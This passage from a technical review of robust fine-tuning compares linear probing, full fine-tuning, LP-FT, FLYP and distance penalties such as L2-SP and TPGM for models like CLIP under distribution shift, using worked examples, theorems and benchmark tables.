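| Fine-tuning | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | 1 | 0.625 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly. Fine-tuning did so partly by increasing $B_1$, so the head stopped at 0.884 instead of reaching 1.414. At $(0,1)$, no such increase makes up for the small head, so the prediction is too low.

Stopping early would not help, because the prediction at $(0,1)$ is closest to the truth at the end of fine-tuning. The prediction is $0.707v$, and it rises from 0 to 0.625 as $v$ rises steadily from 0 to 0.884.

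A better starting head would reduce the distortion. If $v$ started at 1, the same calculation would give a prediction of 0.80 at $(0,1)$. If it started at $\sqrt2$, the training error would be zero at the start, so fine-tuning would not change any parameters.

### The general result

Kumar and colleagues turn this pattern into a lower bound on OOD error, their Theorem 3.3. The bound holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

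$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{OOD}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

- $L_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is the average squared error on OOD inputs.
- $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over OOD inputs. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$, is positive if these inputs extend in every direction, including those missing from the training data.
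- $S^\perp$ is the set of directions perpendicular to all training inputs, and $R_0$ is the set of directions that the pre-trained features respond to (the row space of $B_0$). The cosine lies between 0 and 1. It is the length of the part of a unit vector in $R_0$ that falls in $S^\perp$, for whichever vector makes that part shortest.
- $k$ is the number of features.
- $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ are the true weights, made up of an ideal encoder $B_\star$ and an ideal head $v_\star$.
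- $\varphi$ is the alignment error of the starting head, defined by $\varphi^2 = \lvert (v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\rvert$.
- $\epsilon$ is the error in the pre-trained features, meaning the distance between $B_0$ and $B_\star$ after the best possible rotation.

The proof drops constant factors, so the formula is a better guide to what the error depends on than to its size. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the formula as written gives a lower bound of 0.24 for the worked example, and the actual error is 0.375.

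Suppose, for contradiction, that the model became accurate everywhere at some point in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged in directions absent from the training data, so to be accurate there, the head would have to be close to the ideal head $v_\star$. But the head started far from $v_\star$, and by the invariant, moving it that far requires a change in the encoder. That change falls entirely on the training directions and makes the model wrong there. Because the invariant holds throughout fine-tuning, this is true at every stopping point. In the worked example, a head of $\sqrt2$ would be right at $(0,1)$, but the invariant would then force $B_1$ to 1.58, and the model would predict 2.24 at $(1,0)$, where the correct value is 1.

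As the pre-trained features approach the ideal ones, the OOD error of linear probing shrinks to zero, while that of fine-tuning does not. This result assumes that the ID data span only some directions and that the useful features lie partly inside and partly outside those directions. On ID data, fine-tuning does better if the pre-trained features are imperfect, because it can correct them and fit the data exactly. Linear probing leaves some error because no head on the frozen features can fit the data exactly.

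The feature error $\epsilon$ enters the bound with a minus sign, so the guarantee weakens as the features get worse and eventually becomes trivial. Kumar and colleagues explain that feature error can cancel error from fine-tuning. In the worked example, if $B_0$ points 15 degrees too far towards the second coordinate, fine-tuning predicts 0.81 at $(0,1)$, which is closer to the truth than linear probing's 1.73. If $B_0$ is 15 degrees off in the other direction, linear probing is closer, predicting 0.58 compared with 0.42 for fine-tuning.

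### Checks on real networks

Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts to see whether the ranking holds outside the linear model. They used CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and ResNet-50s with several kinds of pre-training for the rest. They selected learning rates and stopping points on ID validation data. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Fine-tuning data → OOD data | ID, fine-tuning | ID, linear probe | OOD, fine-tuning | OOD, linear probe |
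|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL (the same kinds of object from another source) | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 (a near-copy) | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of 30 broad classes) | 93.6 | 90.6 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of 17 animal classes) | 97.1 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet (sketches → photographs, clip art, paintings) | 84.5 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 79.7 |
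| FMoW (North America → Africa and Europe) | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-V2 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R | 81.7 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-Sketch | 81.7 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| Average (6 ID datasets, 10 OOD datasets) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Linear probing did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, are near-copies of the fine-tuning data, which fits the theory's requirement of a large shift. Linear probing's average advantage is 7 points, but its median advantage is 4.5, because DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for most of the average gap. DomainNet is also a poor example of a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, because fine-tuning was worse on both.

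The comparison is cleaner on Living-17 with a CLIP ResNet-50, where linear probing and fine-tuning both scored 94.7% on in-distribution data. On out-of-distribution data, linear probing scored 78.6% and fine-tuning only 67.3%.

To test whether early stopping would close the gap, the researchers used the OOD data itself to choose the settings for both methods. Fine-tuning improved from 59.3% to 61.3%, still well below linear probing at 67.1%. The ranking changed only on FMoW, where fine-tuning reached 40.2% and linear probing 37.1%. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness peaks partway through fine-tuning. These results don't conflict with that finding, because they compare fine-tuning with a linear probe on the same features.

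A direct test also supported the claim that linear probing needs good pre-trained features to beat fine-tuning out of distribution. With an older pre-trained network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, fine-tuning beat linear probing on the OOD part of Living-17, by 71% to 66%. In the main comparison, linear probing did better on FMoW, unlike in the results of Goyal and colleagues, perhaps because Kumar and colleagues had deliberately chosen a network pre-trained on unlabelled satellite images.

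The choice of pre-trained model also matters for brain recordings. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports that fine-tuning did worse than a probe on frozen features in 28 of 109 conditions. The model EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, while CBraMod gained in 19 of 25. The study attributes the losses to feature distortion, but this is an inference because it compared only the two methods' accuracies.

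Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Living-17 moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. ID features also moved more than OOD features on Entity-30 and DomainNet, but less on FMoW.

These measurements support the theory only weakly. In the linear model, features do not move in directions absent from the training data, but in the real network the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID features (0.0167 versus 0.0188). An average distance also doesn't show whether the movement was in a harmful direction, or whether this difference caused the 4-point loss in OOD accuracy.

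Another limit is the assumption that the head starts out random or at zero. CLIP's zero-shot classifier is already well aligned with the features, but when Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned from it, the model still lost accuracy on the ImageNet variants, so a badly aligned starting head is only part of the explanation.

### Deep networks: prediction errors and the size of the head

Later work extends the analysis to deep networks by treating fine-tuning as a small change around the pre-trained weights. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In this approximation, one pass through the training data changes the features $\phi(x)$ of an input $x$ by

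$$\phi^{\mathrm{FT}}(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta^{\phi}(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ is the starting head, and $\delta_i$ is the error on training example $x_i$, meaning the correct label minus the predicted probabilities. The kernel $\Theta^{\phi}(x,x_i)$ measures how strongly an update on $x_i$ moves the features of $x$.

For a linear encoder, the kernel is proportional to the inner product of $x$ and $x_i$, so it is zero when they are perpendicular. This recovers the result that features stay fixed in directions absent from the training data. In a deep network, the kernel can be nonzero for unfamiliar inputs, so their features can change too. This fits the Living-17 measurements better than the linear model does.

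The formula also shows that features change less when the starting error $\delta_i$ is small. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, describe the training accuracy and loss at the start as setting the "energy" available for changing the features. They found that the features end up further from the original ones as this energy increases.

The other factor is the size of the head. Doubling $V_0$ doubles the first step in the features but quadruples the effect of that step on the outputs, because the network uses the head both to compute the feature update and to turn the new features into class scores. The network can then fit the labels with less feature movement overall. Tomihari and Sato tested this on RoBERTa, a language model, by rescaling the head before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. Training a linear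 probe enlarges the head considerably. On one small text dataset, the head's norm rose from about 0.95 to 24.8, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.96.

The approximation is taken around the starting weights, so it leaves out later changes in the head. If the head starts at zero, the formula predicts no feature change, but in the worked example $B_1$ grew by 60% from that start because the head grew during training. Tomihari and Sato name the kernel approximation and the single pass through the data as their main limitations.

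### Simplicity bias

Feature distortion concerns directions that the training data do not cover. A model can also go wrong in the directions they do cover by relying on whichever cue is easiest to learn, a tendency known as simplicity bias. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) argue that a theory of fine-tuning needs to account for both.

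The training images are "dominoes", each of which joins a CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. The picture determines the label, but the digit also matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training examples. A model can therefore score well on them using only the digit. The OOD test replaces the CIFAR-10 pictures with ones from STL and pairs them with random digits, so a model that uses only the digit scores about 10%. The table gives accuracy on this test, in percent, for a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and for one trained from scratch.

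| Matching digits in training | Linear probe | Fine-tuning | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 18.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 10.6 |

The change of picture source doesn't explain the drop. When the digits still matched, the model fine-tuned at 99% scored 99.3% on the STL dominoes, above the linear probe's 93.9%. The fine-tuned model relied on the digit, even though the frozen features let a linear probe recognise most of the pictures. Digits and pictures both vary in the training data, so this failure can arise without any unseen direction, when the model uses a non-core feature (the digit) instead of the core one (the picture).

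Trivedi and colleagues also found that how much the features change is a poor guide to the harm done. They compared networks before and after fine-tuning with a similarity score that equals 1 if the two sets of features match. The features changed more on CIFAR-10, where the score was 0.68, than on Living-17, where it was 0.78. Yet fine-tuning had better out-of-distribution accuracy than linear probing on CIFAR-10 (87.5% to 81.9%, averaged over STL and CIFAR-10.1) and did worse on Living-17 (71.7% to 81.2%).

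Their CIFAR-10 result partly contradicts Kumar and colleagues, who found that linear probing scored 2.7 points higher than fine-tuning on STL. Both groups used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2. Whether linear probing or fine-tuning does better on a moderate shift like this one evidently depends on details of the training.

Not every kind of simplicity is harmful. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a network's output bends along straight lines between pairs of inputs. Among CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, those with smoother outputs had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. But that gap does not measure robustness to a shift, and a model that reads only the digit on a domino could also have a smooth output.

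### Layer scales and missing features

Kumar and colleagues' theorem fixes the scale of the pre-trained encoder, but the result of fine-tuning depends on that scale. In the worked example, multiplying $B_0$ by 3 raises the prediction at $(0,1)$ from 0.625 to 0.98, and halving $B_0$ lowers the prediction to 0.34. The larger the encoder's initial weights, the smaller the relative change fine-tuning makes to them.

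Changing the features more can help on other tasks. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita and colleagues (2026) derive exact formulas for the error of diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own chain of weights. They find four regimes of fine-tuning, which differ in how well the network can reuse its old features and refine them. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers lets the network do both, which improves accuracy on tasks that need only some of the pre-trained features. The task in the worked example, however, needs the pre-trained feature unchanged, so any refinement does harm.

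Some tasks require a feature the model did not learn in pre-training. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) analyse a non-linear network whose correct output is a sum of $m+1$ features. The network starts with $m$ of them correct and one small, randomly initialised unit to learn the last. Linear probing cannot solve this task because the missing feature is not in the encoder.

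Their solution is to train the head much faster than the encoder. In the limit where the head is always optimal for the current features, each unit keeps its original length and can only change direction, at a rate inversely proportional to its squared length. The small spare unit therefore turns quickly towards the missing feature while the pre-trained units hardly move. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the number of training examples needed grows with the input dimension $d$ but not with $m$, whereas learning all the features from scratch takes on the order of $m \times d$ examples. The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular to one another and that $d$ is at least on the order of $m^2$.

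In a simulation with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, the fast head caused almost no distortion and gave much lower test error than ordinary fine-tuning, although both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly. Linear probing before fine-tuning only delayed the distortion, because a probe trained without the missing feature learns the wrong weights for the others, which fine-tuning then readjusts.

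This is a different problem from the one Kumar and colleagues analysed. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and 4,000 random examples cover all 500 directions. The damage comes from having too few examples to determine the whole network. Some evidence suggests that training the head faster also helps under distribution shift. When Kumar and colleagues gave the head a learning rate ten times that of the encoder on Living-17, fine-tuning closed part of its OOD gap to linear probing.

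## Does a better starting head or the original training loss limit the damage?

Two simple changes to fine-tuning recover much of the accuracy that CLIP loses on ImageNet's variants: training the head before the encoder, and keeping the contrastive loss from pre-training instead of switching to cross-entropy. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, standard fine-tuning lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's average accuracy on the five variants from 58.7% to 54.8%, and either change raised it to just over 60%. Later reruns found less consistent gains, and nobody has fully explained why the contrastive loss helps.

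### Linear probing, then fine-tuning

According to the distortion theorem, the damage comes from a starting head that is far from the right one. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which first trains a linear head on frozen features, then trains that head and the encoder together. Practitioners had occasionally used this method before, but not to improve robustness.

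Kumar and colleagues' Proposition 3.7 covers the case where the pre-trained features are perfect. As in the earlier worked example, linear probing then fits the training data exactly with a head that is right for every input, so the fine-tuning that follows changes nothing and the OOD error stays at zero. The result is limited because there is no reason to fine-tune perfect features. They could not prove an upper bound on the error for imperfect features.

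A small example with an imperfect feature shows what the second step can add. Suppose the true function is $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and the model has one feature, $B_0 = (0.64, 0.48, 0.60)$, whose three entries should be equal. The training data contain only the inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, each with output 1. The balancedness invariant again determines where fine-tuning ends.

| Method | Head | Prediction at (1,0,0) | Prediction at (0,1,0) | Prediction at (0,0,1) |
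|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probing | 1.750 | 1.12 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 1.063 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| LP-FT | 1.753 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |

Linear probing cannot fit both training inputs, because the first two entries of the feature differ. LP-FT changes both entries to 0.57 and hardly moves the head, so the prediction for the unseen direction stays close to the truth. Fine-tuning from zero raises both entries to 0.94, which leaves the head too small for the third entry.

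On the datasets of Kumar and colleagues, LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy in-distribution (ID) and 68.9% out-of-distribution (OOD). It beat standard fine-tuning by 0.6 points ID and 9.6 points OOD, and linear probing by 2.8 points ID and 2.7 points OOD. Higher ID accuracy does not fully explain the improvement under shift. At points in training where both LP-FT and standard fine-tuning scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and standard fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

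LP-FT scored within about one point of the linear probe on the OOD parts of Entity-30, Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW. About 60% of its average lead over linear probing under shift comes from the two CIFAR-10 tests, where adapting the features helped. On CIFAR-10.1, for example, LP-FT reached 93.5% and the linear probe 82.7%. LP-FT clearly failed only on ID accuracy on FMoW, where it scored 51.8% and standard fine-tuning scored 56.5%, perhaps because the pre-trained features were not good enough.

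LP-FT also changed the features much less than standard fine-tuning did, as the theory predicts. On Living-17 it moved them by an average of 0.0011 for ID images and 0.0009 for OOD images, nearly 20 times less than standard fine-tuning. The reduction for ID images ranged from about 9 times on FMoW to about 1,000 times on DomainNet.

Some of this difference may come from the learning rate. For ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried rates for LP-FT's second step that were ten times lower than those they tried for standard fine-tuning. They report that their comparisons were not particularly sensitive to the rate. But in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, the rate had a large effect on accuracy under shift, so a comparison at matched rates would be more convincing.

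### CLIP already has a reasonable head

The standard fine-tuning baseline of Goyal and colleagues already started from CLIP's zero-shot head, so a random head cannot explain its loss of robustness. However, the zero-shot head scores only 68.3% on ImageNet, compared with 79.9% for a linear probe, so it leaves more error for fine-tuning to remove by changing the features. Replacing it with the probed head raised average OOD accuracy after fine-tuning from 54.8% to 60.5%, which suggests that the starting head matters.

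But even with the better head, LP-FT lost accuracy on the harder variants. It scored 73.5% on ImageNet-R and 47.6% on ImageNet-A, below the zero-shot model's 77.7% and 50.0%. Its average is higher than the zero-shot model's mainly because it gained 10 points on ImageNet-V2. On the unfamiliar cameras of iWildCam, LP-FT scored 34.7 and standard fine-tuning 35.0, so the better head made no detectable difference.

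A fully trained head can also keep the features from adapting enough. When the pre-trained features do not suit the task, Ren and colleagues recommend stopping the probing step before it converges. A probe can also rely on an easy but misleading cue, so Trivedi and colleagues modify the probe to reduce this bias before fine-tuning begins.

### Fine-tuning with the pre-training loss

Standard fine-tuning replaces CLIP's original task of matching images to captions with classification over a fixed list of classes. Goyal and colleagues remove this difference with a method called "finetune like you pretrain" (FLYP). Each training step works as follows:

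1. Take a batch of labelled images, 512 for ImageNet or 256 for the other datasets.
2. Turn each label into a caption by putting the class name into a randomly chosen template, such as "a photo of a small {class}".
3. Compute CLIP's contrastive loss over all images and captions in the batch.
4. Update both the image encoder and the text encoder to reduce that loss.

There is no separate head. The fine-tuned encoders classify new images in the same way as zero-shot CLIP.

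The table gives the ViT-B/16 results as ID / OOD scores, with the usual metrics for each dataset.

| Method | ImageNet | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.4 / 54.8 | 48.1 / 35.0 | 68.5 / 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 / 60.5 | 49.7 / 34.7 | 68.4 / 40.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 / 60.2 | 52.2 / 35.6 | 68.6 / 41.3 |

FLYP scores 4.2 points higher than standard fine-tuning on average across the seven OOD test sets (the five ImageNet variants and the two WILDS datasets). Nearly all of this gain comes from the ImageNet variants. On iWildCam, the OOD gain of 0.6 points is smaller than the 95% confidence interval of ±1.2, although the ID gain of 4.1 points is clear. On FMoW, the OOD gain of 2.1 points is hard to explain by chance.

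FLYP and LP-FT perform equally well on average under distribution shift. FLYP's reported lead of more than a point appears only after averaging each fine-tuned model's weights with the pre-trained weights.

Neither LP-FT nor FLYP preserves much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The zero-shot model scores 6.5 points higher on V2 than its ImageNet accuracy predicts, based on the logit trend of Andreassen and colleagues. This excess falls to 0.8 points after standard fine-tuning, 1.2 after LP-FT and 0.9 after FLYP.

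### What the ablations rule out

FLYP differs from standard fine-tuning in several ways. Goyal and colleagues ran ablations, changing one component at a time, to find which differences matter.

The first ablation replaced FLYP's contrastive loss with cross-entropy but still trained both encoders and used the captions' embeddings as the head. This lowered the ID score on iWildCam by 2 points and the OOD score by 0.6, and on ImageNet it did much worse than FLYP. Training the text encoder and using the relations it captures between class names therefore cannot explain all of FLYP's gain.

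The contrastive loss alone is not enough either. Freezing the text encoder while keeping the contrastive loss lowered performance on iWildCam by 2.5 points ID and 1.3 points OOD, and also lowered it on ImageNet. The OOD drop on iWildCam is small compared with the variation between runs, so the ID drop is the stronger evidence there.

Caption variety can be ruled out more firmly, because using a single template instead of 80 on ImageNet changed neither ID nor OOD accuracy.

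An apparent flaw in the method is that a batch often contains several images of the same class, and the loss treats their captions as wrong answers for one another. PatchCamelyon, a dataset of tissue images, has only two classes, so about half the captions in a batch are correct for any given image. In another ablation, Goyal and colleagues masked these matches so that they no longer counted as errors, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

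The collisions are less harmful than they look. Suppose there is one caption per class, and a batch contains $n_c$ images of class $c$. For an image of class $y$ with similarity $s_c$ to the caption of class $c$, the image-to-caption half of the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{s_c/\tau}} \;=\; -\log\frac{n_y\,e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{s_c/\tau}} + \log n_y$$

The first term on the right is a cross-entropy in which each class is weighted by its count in the batch. The second term is constant and does not affect training. Duplicate captions therefore do not push an image away from its own class.

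The counts appear in training but not in prediction, which favours rare classes at test time. This could explain part of FLYP's gain in macro F1 on iWildCam, where some species are rare, but Goyal and colleagues did not test it. The same effect cannot explain the ImageNet results, because ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size. The caption-to-image half of the loss, which has no counterpart in cross-entropy, may also matter. It is lowest when all the images of a class in the batch are equally similar to their caption.

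Adding cross-entropy to FLYP's loss also made the results worse overall. With the two losses weighted equally, iWildCam scores fell from 53.0 to 50.4 ID and from 38.1 to 37.6 OOD. On FMoW, the OOD score fell by 1.3 points while the ID score rose by 0.5. FLYP alone scored 2.5 points higher OOD on iWildCam in this comparison than in the main results, so the half-point drop in that score means little.

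Goyal and colleagues conclude that FLYP works because it matches the pre-training procedure exactly, and they call explaining why this helps an open challenge. Their ablations rule out several simple explanations but do not establish this one. A more direct test would be to use a contrastive loss to fine-tune a model pre-trained in some other way. FLYP also does not match pre-training exactly, since its captions contain only a class name and a template, and its ImageNet batches are 64 times smaller than CLIP's pre-training batches. Halving FLYP's batch size lowered OOD accuracy by about 1 point on ImageNet and 0.5 on FMoW, but did not lower it on iWildCam.

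### Reruns with stronger baselines and other models

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh et al., 2023) compared the same methods on three sizes of CLIP. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the five ImageNet variants.

| CLIP model | Zero-shot | Standard fine-tuning | LP-FT | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.5 | 42.0 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.4 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
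| ViT-L/14 | 70.9 | 66.0 | 64.1 | 71.4 |

LP-FT helped only with ViT-B/16, the model on which Goyal and colleagues had tested it. With ViT-L/14, it was almost 2 points worse than standard fine-tuning. FLYP did better than standard fine-tuning with all three models, but by less than one point with ResNet-50.

In the rerun with ViT-B/16, FLYP's advantage over standard fine-tuning shrank from 5.4 points to 1.9, mainly because the baseline was stronger. The ObjectNet results are hard to compare because the two groups report different scores even for the zero-shot model. On the other four variants, FLYP averaged 60.5% in the original study and 60.6% in the rerun, while standard fine-tuning rose from 55.3% to 58.7%, so FLYP's gain on those variants fell by almost two thirds. A different learning rate could produce such a change.

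The fine-tuned models are also too confident under shift. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the ImageNet variants, Oh and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.07 for zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16, 0.22 after standard fine-tuning, 0.15 after LP-FT and 0.18 after FLYP.

Tomihari and Sato connect LP-FT's overconfidence to the large head weights that linear probing produces. Dividing the class scores by a suitable constant after training largely corrects this overconfidence without changing the predicted classes. On one text dataset, it reduced LP-FT's largest calibration error from 64% to 14%.

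### Does the contrastive loss protect the features?

Oh and colleagues also offer a partial theory of robustness, an upper bound on OOD error that is smaller when a model is well calibrated on ID data and none of its features is nearly a combination of the others. The bound contains the term $d/\sigma_{\min}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their normalised covariance matrix. Since $\sigma_{\min}$ cannot exceed 1, the term is at least $d$, while the error is at most 1. The bound therefore cannot predict how large the error will be, though it can suggest what to improve.

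In their experiments, they added self-distillation, which trains the model to match the predictions of a slowly updated average of its earlier weights. With cross-entropy, this raised OOD accuracy from 57.5% to 60.7%. The contrastive loss reached 59.4% without self-distillation and 62.3% with it. The contrastive loss therefore helps, but a model can match the robustness it gives on its own by using self-distillation with cross-entropy instead. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) supports this conclusion with a method that trains only the image encoder, uses cross-entropy, and matches the best robust fine-tuning methods on ImageNet and its variants.

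The captions may matter as much as the loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain: Boosting Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-language Models* (2026) tested FLYP's loss on adversarial images. The loss improved neither robustness nor ordinary accuracy over earlier methods when the captions were made from ImageNet labels, but robustness improved significantly with real image and text pairs from the web. Adversarial changes differ from natural shifts, but the result suggests that the loss alone doesn't reproduce the benefits of pre-training.

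FLYP alters the pre-trained features. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) measured the distances between pairs of embeddings before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. With FLYP, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.825, where 1 would mean that the pattern of distances had not changed.

They then tested zero-shot accuracy on ten other datasets, including flowers, cars and satellite images, where the original CLIP averaged 66.0%. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, this fell to 35.7% with standard fine-tuning, 51.0% with LP-FT and 49.5% with FLYP. After fine-tuning on FMoW, FLYP averaged 45.1%, barely above standard fine-tuning at 44.6%, while LP-FT averaged 57.9%. Continuing with the pre-training loss evidently does not stop a model from losing other abilities when the new data cover only one task.

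Fine-tuning with the original loss also does not make a model rely on the right features. *StarFT* (2025) examined accuracy on subgroups of images and found that FLYP still learned spurious correlations from ImageNet. This is unsurprising, because the contrastive loss, like cross-entropy, does not favour features of an animal over those of a background that always appears with it. For this reason, *Dual Risk Minimization* (2024) uses FLYP's loss only as its average-risk term and adds a second term for the worst case.

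## What do penalties for moving away from the pre-trained model preserve?

FLYP keeps CLIP's original training loss, but it still changes the features considerably. A more direct way to protect them is to penalise the model for moving away from its pre-trained state. The training loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

where $R$ measures the distance from the pre-trained model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ this is standard fine-tuning, and as $\lambda$ grows the model stays closer to the original. Some methods impose a hard limit instead of a penalty, for the same purpose.

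The methods differ mainly in whether they measure distance in the weights, the features or the outputs. Their reported gains over standard fine-tuning range from 0.2 to 9 points with CLIP ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet variants. None of these distance measures distinguishes a feature that defines a class from one that merely occurs with it.

### Closeness in weights, features and outputs

Two models can be close in one of these senses and far apart in another. For example, suppose a model takes two numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, computes one feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and multiplies it by a head $v$. It predicts one of two classes from the sign of the output. The fine-tuning data contain only the input $(1,0)$.

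| Model | $v$ | $(b_1, b_2)$ | Distance in weights | Feature, output at (1,0) | Feature, output at (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Rescaled | 0.1 | (10, 10) | 12.8 | 10, 1 | 10, 1 |
| Reversed head | −1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Altered encoder | 1 | (1, −1) | 2 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

The rescaled model's weights and features are far from the original's, but its output is the same for every input. Reversing the head changes every prediction without changing any features. The model with the altered encoder matches the original on the training input, so a penalty on features or outputs there would be zero, but the model gets the unseen input wrong. A low penalty on ID images therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still behaves like the original on other images.

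Such a penalty can still help, because training does not produce arbitrary changes. In the earlier example of feature distortion, standard fine-tuning predicted 0.625 at $(0,1)$, where the correct value was 1. Any penalty on the change in the training input's feature would have corrected this. At the end of training, the encoder would be back at its original value, and the head would have to reach 1.414 to fit the label. The prediction at $(0,1)$ would then be exactly 1, even though the penalty never used that input. Only experiments can show how far this carries over to real networks.

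### Limits on the weights

L2-SP (the SP stands for "starting point"), which Li, Grandvalet and Davoine introduced in 2018, penalises the squared distance between the current weights $\theta$ and the pre-trained weights $\theta_0$:

$$R_{\text{L2-SP}}(\theta) = \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

A penalty on the total change in the weights allows any change that is small overall, whichever features it affects. The penalty also treats all weights alike, although some affect the outputs far more than others.

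Goyal and colleagues tested L2-SP on CLIP ViT-B/16. Compared with standard fine-tuning, L2-SP raised average accuracy on the five ImageNet variants from 54.8% to 57.9% and ImageNet accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6%. It produced no detectable gain on WILDS, possibly because zero-shot CLIP is so weak on the two datasets tested that staying close to it helps little. The out-of-distribution score went from 35.0 to 35.3 on iWildCam and from 39.2 to 39.4 on FMoW, and both differences are within the confidence intervals.

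A single limit for the whole network may be too crude. The Trainable Projected Gradient Method (TPGM) of Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, gives each layer its own radius $\gamma$. If a layer has moved further than its radius, TPGM pulls it back to the boundary:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{\theta - \theta_0}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert/\gamma\right)}$$

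For example, a layer that has moved a distance of 5 with a radius of 2 keeps 40% of its change. Searching for good radii by trial and error is hopeless, because a base-sized vision transformer has 154 groups of parameters, and even two options per group would give more than $10^{45}$ combinations. TPGM learns the radii instead:

1. Update the weights on training data as usual.
2. Freeze the weights and adjust the radii by gradient descent to lower the loss on validation data.
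3. Project each layer to within its radius.

TPGM learned smaller radii for layers near the input than for layers near the output, which fits the common view that early layers compute more general features. Compared with standard fine-tuning, it raised accuracy on sketches by a relative 22% after training on DomainNet's photographs and 10% after training on ImageNet.

Tian and colleagues support the method with a bound for a linear model whose true weights are $\theta_\star$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the fine-tuning change that projection keeps, and let $\epsilon = \lVert\theta_0-\theta_\star\rVert$ be the error of the pre-trained weights. Let $\tau$ and $\tau_\perp$ be the average sizes of the parts of a new input that lie inside and outside the directions the training data cover. Then

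$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\tilde\theta^\top x - y\rvert \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon\,\tau \;+\; \left(\epsilon + \alpha\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\right)\tau_\perp$$

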